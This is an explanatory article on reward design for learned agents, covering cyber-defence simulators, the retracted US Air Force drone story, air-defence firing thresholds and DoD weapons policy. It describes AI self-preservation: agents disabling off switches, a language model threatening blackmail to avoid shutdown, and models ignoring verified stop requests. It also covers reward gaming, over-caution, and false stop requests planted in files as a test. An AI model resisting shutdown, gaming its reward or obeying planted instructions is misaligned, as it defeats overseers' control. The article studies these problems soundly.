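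The two rewards that included a point for a clean network were clearly better, both on average and in the worst cases. They also came first when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. (The paper's breakdown by network size contains an error. It lists an average of 8.73 compromised machines for the usual dense reward in a network of only five. The overall average of 6.21 implies about 1.7 there, so it seems to be unaffected.)

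The order of play mattered a great deal in the largest network, which had 50 machines.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| Usual dense | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |
| Dense negative | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| Sparse negative | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |

When the attacker and defender moved in a fixed order, nearly all the agents trained with either of the first two rewards found the best possible policy. When the order was random, the attacker sometimes moved twice before the defender could respond, and agents trained with the sparse positive reward lost more than half the network on average. The best of them lost only 0.94 machines, so a good policy existed but training rarely found it. Bates and colleagues consider the random order the most realistic because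 real attackers don't wait for the defender to act. Under that order, the sparse positive reward had only a modest advantage in the largest network.

### A penalty that disappears

The sparse negative reward did worst because the agent stops learning from it too early. At first the attacker often takes the whole network, and the agent learns from the penalties to prevent that. Once at least one machine always survives, every episode scores zero, so an agent that saves one machine out of 50 gets the same reward as one that saves all 50.

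When the attacker moved first, these agents had an average reward of 0.0, the highest possible, even though an average of 9.3 machines were compromised. The agents remained active, restoring a machine in 68 of every 100 steps and placing a decoy in 32, according to the paper's appendices. However, their reward gave them no reason to use those actions where they would stop the attacker.

The problem was not that the reward was negative. In a ten-machine network, the researchers subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that the agent scored 0 for a clean network and −1 if any machine was compromised. With decoys available and a fixed order of play, all 25 agents still found the best policy. A penalty for losing any machine continues until the network is clean, whereas a penalty for losing every machine ends as soon as one is safe. (Subtracting a constant could not tempt these agents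 to end an episode early, as it could the rover, because every episode lasted 100 steps.)

Sparse negative agents also did badly in MiniCAGE, where they lost a point only when the attacker disrupted the key server. The attacker did so 4.93 times per episode, more often than with any other reward. The fading signal can't fully explain this result, because the agents still received about five penalties per episode. Perhaps the penalty came too late for them to learn which earlier decision had let the attacker through. They made 17 of their 29 restores per episode on the key server and only seven on the user computers, where the attack began.

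### Does a sparse reward lower the risk?

MiniCAGE has different kinds of machine, so it is a better test of whether the agents protect what matters.

| Result in MiniCAGE | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Usual dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the key server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
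| Restores per episode | 66 | 75 | 86 |
| Competition score per step, mean | −1.37 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| Competition score per step, median | −0.97 | −0.96 | −1.09 |

On average, the sparse positive agents had 9% fewer compromised machines than those trained with the usual reward. They restored machines less often, even though their reward did not penalise restores, and they made 63 of their 66 restores on user computers. The agents trained with the usual reward made 57 of their 86 restores on company servers, which are closer to the attacker's goal.

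The usual reward encourages this. In the formula given by Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the agent loses 1 point for a restore, 0.1 per step for a compromised user computer, 1 per step for a compromised server and 10 for disruption of the key server. Restoring a user computer therefore raises the score only if the attacker would otherwise have held it for more than ten steps, unless the agent learns that the attacker will use it to reach the servers.

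Bates and colleagues' results in Yawning Titan support their conclusion that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies, but their results in MiniCAGE do not. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents did worse in the worst 5% of cases and let the attacker disrupt the key server about nine times as often. The worst cases were also worse with the second learning algorithm (2.97 against 2.32). The sparse positive-negative agents allowed even more disruptions, although they lost a point for each one.

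The ground truth score counts every machine equally, while the competition score distinguishes between a user computer and the key server. On the competition score, the sparse positive agents had a better median but a worse mean, so they were usually slightly better and occasionally much worse. A factory that depends on the key server would probably prefer the usual reward.

In an appendix, Bates and colleagues acknowledge the worse tail and suggest further tuning might fix it. They also suggest that the surest way to protect the key server may be to sacrifice the company servers and trap the attacker there, a strategy they consider untenable in a real network. That is a fair objection to the usual reward, but it doesn't make the sparse reward less risky.

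The agents trained with the usual reward also look poorly trained. They lost about 99 points per episode, whereas the leading competition entries reported by Kiely and colleagues lost 11 to 14 against the same attacker. One entry that used a single policy and the same learning algorithm lost about 17. Since each restore costs a point, that entry can't have made more than about 17 restores per episode on average, compared with 86 in the new study. The original simulator had bugs, including some attacks that did not reliably trigger a penalty, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. But the gap is large, and Bates and colleagues did not tune their training settings. Their results show that sparse rewards can work well without much tuning, but don't show that agents trained with sparse rewards beat a well-trained agent using the usual reward.

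### Restoring machines that are not infected

The agents' use of the restore action also depended on the simulator. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, both kinds of agent rewarded for a clean network restored a machine in all 100 steps, while agents given the usual dense reward did so in 81. About ten of the 100 restores were unnecessary because the attacker did nothing in those steps. When the defender moved first, the sparse positive agents placed decoys in 99 steps and hardly restored anything. With no penalty for restoring, the agents restored sparingly only when another action protected the network better.

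The study also does not describe any ordinary users who would lose work when a machine was restored. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that agents trained without simulated users may learn to defend a network while seriously disrupting normal traffic.

CAGE Challenge 4, a newer competition, includes simulated users. Rice and colleagues examined one of its leading publicly available defenders, KEEP, which restored about 77 machines per 500-step episode. Only 45.6% of them were compromised just before the restore finished, but this is still much better than choosing at random, since the attacker held about 19% of the machines KEEP could restore. Each restore carried a 1-point penalty, and these penalties made up 41% of KEEP's total loss. But KEEP lost only about 190 points per episode, while a defender that did nothing lost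 about 6,590, so KEEP's many unnecessary restores lost far fewer points than it saved by stopping the attacker.

A more realistic test had nearly the opposite result. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used 37 virtual machines with simulated users who exchanged emails and opened files. An automated attacker had two hours to break in. The defenders could isolate a machine or switch it off, and were penalised for the attacker's access and for the services they interrupted. The team trained one defender without false alerts and another with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. It compared them with a fixed rule that responded to every alert, with doing nothing and with five people experienced in reading security logs. The table gives average total penalties with simulated users present, so lower is better.

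| Defender | Attacker on a direct route | Attacker that explored widely |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Learned, trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |

The defender trained without false alerts was the best at keeping the attacker out, but it shut down so much that it had the highest total cost. Against the direct attacker, 89% of its cost came from its own actions. Training with false alerts made the other defender wait more often, in 94% of its decisions compared with 85%, and its total cost was lower against both attackers.

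Doing nothing led to the smallest losses against the direct attacker because that attacker took few valuable machines and the scenario penalised interruptions heavily. Against the exploring attacker, doing nothing led to almost four times the losses of human defence. A defender can't know in advance which attacker it will face, so it has to judge from the alerts how much action is worthwhile. The people did this far better than any of the programs, although only two or three people faced each attacker.

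### Starting with a clean network

Bates and colleagues say that their simulators leave out much of the complexity of real networks, including attackers that adapt or behave in new ways. The ground truth score also requires complete knowledge of which machines are compromised, which is available in a simulator but not in a real network. The sparse positive reward needs similar knowledge during training.

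Hicks and colleagues report that a Dstl programme had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a real system, though this took a great deal of engineering work.

Sparse rewards have an advantage in these simulators because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. The agent can earn its first point immediately and only has to learn how to keep the network clean. A real network may already be compromised when the agent is installed, as Hicks and colleagues note that some attackers enter a network months or years before they act. The agent would then first have to find and remove the intruder, perhaps without any reward until it had finished.

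Bates and colleagues warn that their finding in favour of sparse rewards may not hold where episodes start away from the goal. A rover starts far from the rock it has to reach, and an interceptor starts far from its target, so their designers often need intermediate rewards. Bates and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can design potential-based shaping for a defender that sees only part of its network.

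## The story of the drone that attacked its operator

In June 2023 news outlets wrongly reported that the US Air Force had run a simulation in which a drone killed its human operator. The colonel who told the story retracted the claim that it was a real test but still considered the outcome plausible. That remaining claim is about rewards, and the arithmetic in the earlier sections applies to it.

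### What Hamilton said and what he withdrew

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. The Society published a report on the event, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023). Willison (2023) quotes its account of "one simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each attack. According to that account, training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, and it attacked the operator because the operator's refusals got in the way.

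In the second part of the story, which Gizmodo quotes, the drone learned that it would lose points for killing the operator and then destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it from attacking.

On 2 June the Society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Dunya News' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment", and adding that the Air Force would not need to run it to realise that the outcome was plausible. Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported that Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". She thought his comments had probably been taken out of context,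 whereas Hamilton blamed his own wording.

*U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) reports that Hamilton also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way. His statement does not rule out other tests of military AI, and learned agents had already flown the X-62A in mock dogfights six months earlier.

### What would have to be true

Training could produce the behaviour in the story only under certain conditions:

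1. The operator is part of the simulated world, and the agent can attack them there.
2. A veto costs the agent reward.
3. Training gives the agent a chance to discover that attacking the operator ends the vetoes.

Suppose a mission has ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three of the attacks. An agent that obeys earns 70 points, while one that kills the operator and then attacks all ten sites earns 100. A penalty of more than 30 points for killing the operator would make obedience the better option, but the agent could still earn 100 by destroying the tower if that carried no penalty.

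The third condition is easy to meet once the first one holds. If the operator is one of 1,000 things the agent can shoot at, an untrained agent that fires its first shot at random will hit the operator in about one mission in 1,000. A million simulated missions would give it about 1,000 examples to learn from.

The story also makes sense only if the drone can fire without an answer. If the drone needs a "yes" for every shot, an agent that has destroyed the operator or the tower earns nothing for the rest of the mission. Hamilton's drone supposedly needed a human to make the final decision, so the simulator would have had to treat silence as permission, or at least give points for unapproved attacks.

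### How real agents were trained

None of the training set-ups described earlier is known to meet all of these conditions. The AlphaDogfight simulator contained two aircraft and no operator, so nobody could veto an attack. Selmonaj and colleagues' simulated aircraft could shoot down their teammates, and lost points for it, but the teammates could not stop them. The safety pilots in the X-62A could disconnect the agent, but they sat inside the aircraft it was flying. Public accounts do not say whether the agent's training included disconnections.

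Spacecraft and robots that trained behind a safety filter come closer. Some lost reward whenever the filter overrode them, which meets the second condition. But the filter was a separate program that they could not attack, so they could avoid the penalty only by giving commands the filter would accept.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone that has to reach its destination without hitting other aircraft. A remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system can temporarily take over the steering. The reward covers progress, distance from other aircraft, smooth steering, time, arrival, collisions and the edge of the permitted area. Here too, the reward has no term for overrides, so an override can lower the drone's score only indirectly, for example by delaying it.

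In the study, the drone was more likely to collide after it regained control from its pilot, because its policy relies on a memory of recent traffic and an override disturbs that memory. This danger is much less dramatic than a drone that resists its pilot. The best of three redesigned policies had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard policy and flew just as well without interruptions.

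A closer parallel to Hamilton's story is the infantry team of Aris and colleagues in which one agent walked away from the goal. The agents had no operator to attack, but they learned to delay the event that would stop their reward.

### An off switch within reach

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small simulated warehouse in which an agent could disable its own off switch. The agent lost 1 point per step and earned 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route led through a square where, half the time, an interruption held the agent in place until the episode ended at 100 steps. A button off this route disabled the interruption.

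Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button adds 4. The direct route then earns 42 points without an interruption and loses 100 with one, for an average of −29. Pressing the button first earns 38 every time.

The researchers trained two common types of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. A2C learned to press the button because it learns from the rewards that follow its own choices, including the losses after an interruption. Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions. It estimates the value of each separate move, and a small change to its code made it record the move that was carried out instead of the one it chose. When the interruption replaced a move to the left with a move up into a wall, Rainbow therefore learned that moving up was useless, and still valued moving left as if nothing would stop it.

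Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended this result in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They proved that Q-learning, the method on which Rainbow is based, ends up ignoring any such replacement of its actions. Methods that search only for the policy with the highest total reward instead have an incentive to avoid replacements that reduce their reward, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. The drawback of ignoring replacements is that Q-learning agents also do not learn to avoid damage that changes how their controls work.

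For a drone, the choice of algorithm would help only if the training program recorded a vetoed attack as a decision to hold fire. If it recorded the attack as a shot that had no effect, even a drone trained with Q-learning would earn more reward by preventing vetoes.

### A penalty for disobedience

The obvious fix is to deduct points whenever the drone fires without approval. Suppose each search finds one possible target, the operator approves 60% of the attacks, and the drone earns 10 points for destroying a target, with or without approval. The table shows the average score per search for three penalty sizes.

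| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and obey every veto | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Search and ignore half the vetoes | 8 | 4 | −12 |
| Search and ignore every veto | 10 | 2 | −30 |
| Do not search | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the drone does best by ignoring every veto. With a penalty of 20, it does best by obeying, and a drone that is still learning to obey also gains by searching. With a penalty of 100, obeying is still best, but a drone that ignores half the vetoes loses 12 points per search. It can avoid that loss by finding no targets, but then it gets no more practice, like the rover that waited.

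Even a well-trained drone can score higher by not searching. Suppose the operator approves only 10% of attacks and the drone mistakes 2% of vetoes for approvals because of a poor radio link. With a penalty of 100, each search is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.02 × (10 − 100) = −0.62 points on average, so the best policy is not to search.

Designers could instead give the drone 10 points for holding fire after a veto. It would then gain nothing by removing the operator, but it would get as many points for reporting a farm lorry as for finding a missile launcher.

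Experiments with language models suggest that penalties can work if the reward for the task remains strong. In *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), agents trained with a penalty for breaking rules but no reward for completing the task became passive, and success fell to zero in every run. The paper calls this the "inaction trap". Agents trained with both the penalty and the reward completed simulated administration and customer-service tasks and broke almost no rules. In a harder test with real computer commands, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode, while useful actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The agents rarely completed those tasks with or without the penalty, so this test provides little evidence of its effect on success.

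Li and Shi recommend penalising specific forbidden actions and rewarding the permitted alternative, but never penalising a lack of progress. For the drone, that could mean a small reward for requesting permission to fire. They also show the agent examples of correct behaviour early in training, which would help a drone that has not yet learned to obey.

Another option is to take the decision away from the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. One such mechanism would be a lock that keeps the weapon from firing without a valid approval. As with the limits on the VENOM jets, the agent would need to train with the lock in place.

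### Whether trained agents accept interruption

Recent experiments have tested this mainly in grid worlds and with language models. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent crossing a grid could accept or reject a shutdown signal. Agents trained with a modified reward accepted it, while those trained on other rewards accepted it less than 10% of the time when they were able to refuse.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents indifferent to how long they ran. The agents collected coins in grids that each had a button for delaying shutdown. Training reduced an agent's reward each time it repeated a running time, which encouraged it to vary its choice. According to an updated account of the paper, ordinary agents settled on one running time in each new grid, while the specially trained agents scored about 0.75 on a scale where 1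 means choosing evenly between short and long runs. The specially trained agents also collected 11% to 17% more of the coins available in their chosen time than the ordinary agents did.

That last measure doesn't count the coins an agent misses by stopping early. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent indifferent to its running time will often choose the short run even when a longer one would achieve far more. In a machine with useful work left to do, this would look like over-caution.

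Thorstad also describes the published result that most resembles Hamilton's story. In a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It had not learned to do this by attacking supervisors at random in training. A language model can work out from general knowledge who can stop it, so it can meet the third condition much more easily than a drone controller that learns only by trial and error.

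Such results don't show how often models resist in ordinary use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that the experiments prove the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. Thorstad adds that in one leading study of 13 models, the high rates came from three models, and that clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting stop requests into records of software tasks. When the models could check a digital signature on the request, they failed to comply in an average of 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Some continued even after the check had confirmed the request, writing that they had work to finish. Without the signature check, non-compliance rates on one set of tasks ranged from about 4% to 48%.

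The researchers also hid false stop requests in files that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ignored only 4% of the genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored almost half of the genuine requests but never stopped for a false one. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both tests, so the trade-off between obeying genuine requests and resisting false ones was not strict. This trade-off would matter for an armed drone, because an enemy could stop a drone that obeyed every request by sending it a forged message.

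### A fair warning and a false picture

Hamilton's story is a useful warning about objectives. If a reward counts only destroyed missile sites, every veto is a loss, and an agent that can prevent vetoes has a reason to do so. The CoastRunners boat circled for points because of the same kind of gap between the score and the task. The communication tower also shows why adding penalties one at a time is risky, since each one blocks only a loophole that the designers have already noticed. Hamilton was right that nobody needs to run the experiment to see this. But the calculation doesn't show that a competent team would build a simulator in which the agent can attack its operator and earn points for unapproved strikes.

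The story gives a misleading picture of military practice. An Instagram video that Tuquero checked claimed that a drone in training "had a mind of its own", and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* found several versions on Facebook. People who saw these posts could easily conclude that the Air Force had trained an armed drone and lost control of it, and they would learn nothing about the rules on human judgement that apply to real weapons. The faults that engineers have documented in learned pilots are more ordinary, such as closing in too fast to use the gun or breaking off an attack too early.

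## Air defence and the cost of firing wrongly or not firing

In the best-documented air defence accidents, people operated systems that followed hand-written rules rather than learned ones. These accidents are relevant because official investigations established the consequences of both failing to fire and firing wrongly. The American frigate USS Stark failed to fire at an attacker in 1987, and American crews shot down an airliner in 1988 and two allied aircraft in 2003. A learned air defence agent would also have to choose whether to fire, and its reward function would determine how much risk of each error it accepts.

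### The frigate that held its fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet approached the Stark in the Persian Gulf. Iraq was at war with Iran and the United States was neutral, so Iraqi aircraft regularly passed American warships on their way to attack shipping. The Stark's crew followed the jet on radar and, late in its approach, twice radioed the pilot to ask him to identify himself. The jet fired two Exocet missiles. Both hit the ship, and 37 sailors died.

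The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the crew had barely defended the ship. Its sensors picked up the jet's radar but gave no warning of the missiles, which a lookout saw only moments before the first one struck. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, in standby mode. They armed the decoy launchers too late and did not turn the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

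Sharp concluded that the rules of engagement had allowed the Stark to defend itself before being hit. The crew had not treated the jet as a threat. The Navy removed the captain from command. The United States then revised its rules for the Gulf to stress a captain's duty to protect the ship, and agreed with Iraq on procedures to prevent another mistaken attack.

### The airliner that looked like a fighter

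On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* cites the case to show how serious the consequences of naval decisions under pressure can be.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation recovered data showing that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. In the control room, however, an operator reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still interrogating the area around the airport and had picked up another aircraft there. Others called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The crew repeatedly warned the airliner by radio, but mostly on a military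 frequency that it could not receive. The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

Fogarty's report attributed the misreadings largely to stress and to the crew interpreting the data to fit the attack they expected. The inquiry recommended clearer altitude displays and better coordination with civilian air traffic control, and the Navy later funded a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

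The rules of engagement revised after the attack on the Stark were in force that day and may have made the captain more willing to fire. The false reports of a fighter diving at the ship probably mattered more, because such an aircraft would have looked like a threat under the old rules too.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that can classify targets and fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. One battery destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

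The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of a fault on board. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence. The system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and the operators again accepted the classification.

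A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles. But Patriot had engaged only nine of them, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. Its procedures suited heavy missile attacks, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The task force recommended better identification equipment, better links to other air defence systems and more control for the operators. The British board asked for tighter criteria for identifying missiles. A study of Patriot crews commissioned by the US Army advised rethinking the automation and training operators more thoroughly.

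### The firing threshold

Suppose a contact has probability p of being an attacker. Let M be the cost of sparing an attacker and F the cost of hitting a friend or civilian. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Firing is therefore better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

| Relative costs | Fire when the probability of attack exceeds |
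|---|---|
| M is ten times F | 0.09 |
| M equals F | 0.50 |
| F is ten times M | 0.91 |

This is the break-even rule from the rover example, with a wrong shot in place of the crash. It assumes that the defender must decide now, that correct decisions carry no loss, that every shot hits, that every spared attacker succeeds and that p is accurate. If shots hit only 70% of the time, the benefit and harm of firing shrink equally, so the threshold doesn't change, provided that using up a missile carries no loss. If another weapon would stop 80% of the attackers that get past, the average loss from sparing one falls to 0.2M. With M ten times F, the threshold then rises from 0.09 to 0.33, so a ship with a working last line of defence can hold fire at higher values of p.

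The option to wait can also change the best choice. Suppose the penalty is 1 for firing wrongly (F) and 10 for failing to stop an attacker (M), and the probability that the contact is hostile (p) is 0.2. The average penalty is 0.8 for firing now and 2 for never firing. If another 20 seconds would reveal for certain what the contact is, but would give an attacker a 5% chance of getting through, the average penalty for waiting is only 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.1. Waiting is therefore much the best choice, even though p is above the threshold at which firing now is better than never firing. Firing at once becomes better than waiting only when the delay would let more than 40% of attackers through.

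In all three historical cases, the crew or the system badly misjudged p. The estimate was too low on the Stark and too high on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries. A different threshold might not have saved the airliner, because the captain seems to have thought an attack likely. The clearer displays and identification equipment that the investigators recommended were better remedies in that case.

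The value of F also depends on who is in the aircraft. The attack on the Stark killed 37 people. If M is 37 and F is the 290 people on Flight 655, the threshold is 0.89. If F is the two men in the Tornado, the threshold is 0.05. This calculation is crude, because it counts only deaths and assumes that every attack would kill as many people as the one on the Stark, but it shows why a single penalty for "hitting a friend" is a poor guide. A system that can tell a fighter-sized contact from an airliner-sized one should require much stronger evidence before firing at the airliner-sized one.

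### A ratio that nobody chose

Writing a reward function sets the ratio of F to M, even if the designer has never thought about either. Many designers would also add a reward K for destroying an attacker. An agent that spares an attacker then receives the penalty M and misses the reward K, so the threshold for firing falls to F/(F + M + K).

| Penalty for a missed attacker (M) | Reward for destroying one (K) | Penalty for hitting a neutral (F) | Threshold |
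|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 10 in every column, the best policy is to fire at anything with more than a one-in-three chance of being hostile, even though the reward function looks balanced. In the last row, the designer has left out neutral traffic, perhaps because the simulator contains none, so the best policy is to fire at everything. If each shot also deducts 1 point, the agent fires whenever p exceeds 0.1, and that deduction is the only thing discouraging it from firing at an airliner.

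Discounting also shifts the threshold. Suppose F and M are equal, a wrong shot would hit its victim after 20 time steps, and an attacker that wasn't fired on would arrive after 60. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent counts 82% of F but only 55% of M. Its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so it holds fire more often than its designers intended.

M should also include a term for the agent's own survival, like the one that shaped the simulated combat units. A battery that loses points for its own destruction but not for damage to the town behind it will fire early at threats to itself and too late at threats to the town.

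### From peace to war

The right ratio of F to M depends on the political situation. In peacetime, shooting down an airliner can kill hundreds of people and start a war. In a war, airlines usually avoid the area, and one missed attacker may destroy a base that thousands of people depend on. F therefore tends to fall relative to M when fighting starts, and the threshold should fall too.

War also changes how common attackers are, which affects p but not the threshold. Patriot's experience shows how much this matters. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. With 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, it raises about four false alarms for each real one, so an alarm has only about a 20% chance of being a missile. A crew with a threshold of 0.09 would fire, and about four out of five of its targets would be friendly. For an alarm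 to meet a threshold of 0.91, the classifier could mistake only about one friendly flight in 40,000 for a missile. That figure understates the difficulty, because many batteries may observe the same flight and each could misidentify it.

A learned policy reflects both the costs of errors and the frequency of attackers in its training. Let F be the cost of firing on a harmless contact and M the cost of not firing on an attacker. The evidence ratio is how many times likelier the sensor readings would be from an attacker than from a harmless contact. A defender should fire when this ratio exceeds F/M multiplied by the number of harmless contacts per attacker. Suppose M is ten times F and the simulator contains equal numbers of attackers and harmless contacts. The agent learns to fire when the ratio exceeds 0.1, so it fires even when the evidence points mildly towards a harmless contact. In a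 peacetime sea with 999 harmless contacts per attacker, it should fire only when the ratio exceeds about 100. Its threshold would therefore be about a thousand times too low, although its reward function was exactly what its designers wanted.

One remedy is to have a learned classifier only estimate p and let a commander set the threshold as a visible number. Engineers would check the classifier's estimates against the traffic it will meet in use. Another remedy is to give the agent the cost ratio as an input, like the switch that Aris and colleagues gave their simulated infantry, so that a commander can change it when fighting starts. Someone would have to test the agent at every setting.

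### Assigning interceptors

Most research on automated air defence starts after somebody has identified the attackers, and asks which weapon should fire at which. Operations researchers have studied this as the weapon-target assignment problem since the 1950s. In its basic form, the defender minimises

Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where Vⱼ is the damage attacker j would do, pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i fires at it and 0 otherwise. The product is the chance that attacker j survives every shot, so the whole sum is the expected damage from "leakers", the attackers that get through.

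Reinforcement learning becomes useful when attacks come in waves and the defender has to save missiles for later. Dimitri Bertsekas and colleagues studied this problem in *Missile Defense and Interceptor Allocation by Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (2000). Neuro-dynamic programming is an older name for reinforcement learning with neural networks. They trained networks on simulated attacks to estimate the future losses from each situation, because there were too many situations to calculate the losses exactly. In 2011, Hildegarde Mouton, Jan Roodt and Herman le Roux applied two standard reinforcement learning methods to a simplified version of weapon assignment.

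In such a problem, a wasted shot needs no penalty of its own, because it leaves the agent more likely to lose points to a later attacker. Suppose a defender has two interceptors that each hit 70% of the time, and loses 10 points for each missile that gets through. One missile is approaching, and a second will follow with probability q. Firing both interceptors at the first missile, instead of one, lowers its chance of getting through from 30% to 9%, which saves 2.1 points on average. Keeping one for the second missile saves an average of 7q points (0.7 × 10 × q). The defender should therefore fire both only if q is below 0.3.

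Designers may still add a fixed penalty per shot to discourage waste or speed up learning, but a fixed penalty is correct for only one value of q. If the penalty is 3, the agent will never fire the second interceptor at the first missile, even when no more missiles are coming and the interceptor has no other use. If the penalty is close to zero and each training episode contains only one wave, the agent will learn to empty its launchers.

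The basic formula also has no term for neutral traffic. Raising the penalty for every shot could help protect merchant ships, but it would also weaken the defence against confirmed attackers. A separate penalty for harm to neutral traffic, or a separate limit on it as in constrained reinforcement learning, avoids this. With a limit of zero, however, the agent would hold fire whenever a merchant ship was close, so an attacker could approach from behind one.

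According to Sumability's *AI Learns Naval Defense Tactics Through Trial and Error*, the American defence contractor Leidos and the software company Domino Data Lab used reinforcement learning in a wargame to defeat attacks on a naval fleet without harming nearby commercial vessels. The summary does not give the reward weights, the number of attacks that got through or how many shots the agent declined to take. Without those figures, a result with no damage to merchant ships may only reflect a reluctance to fire.

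### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It aims in part to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force that harm people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The original version had the same aim, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012.

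The Department of Defense requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. After the weapon enters service, officials must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require new tests, to ensure it still avoids unintended engagements.

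The directive has no equivalent term for an attack the weapon should have stopped but didn't, though it covers such failures in general terms. It requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and a Phalanx that did not fire at an incoming missile would not meet that requirement. The glossary's definition of "failure" also includes a system being unable to perform as intended. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the definition repeats the 2012 list of possible causes, such as human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. But the specific duties to monitor and intervene all concern the use of force on the wrong target.

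Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if a person supervises them and they target objects, not people. This exemption fits the threshold rule, because M is high and there is little time to wait. It also covers the kind of work Patriot was doing in 2003.

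A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or expected targets have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. A new reward function could move a learned weapon's threshold from 0.91 to 0.09 without changing its hardware or list of targets. It is a matter of judgement whether this would count as a substantial change. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite mostly added clarifications, including a flowchart of the approval process, and imposed no major new limits.

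### The rewrite ordered in 2026

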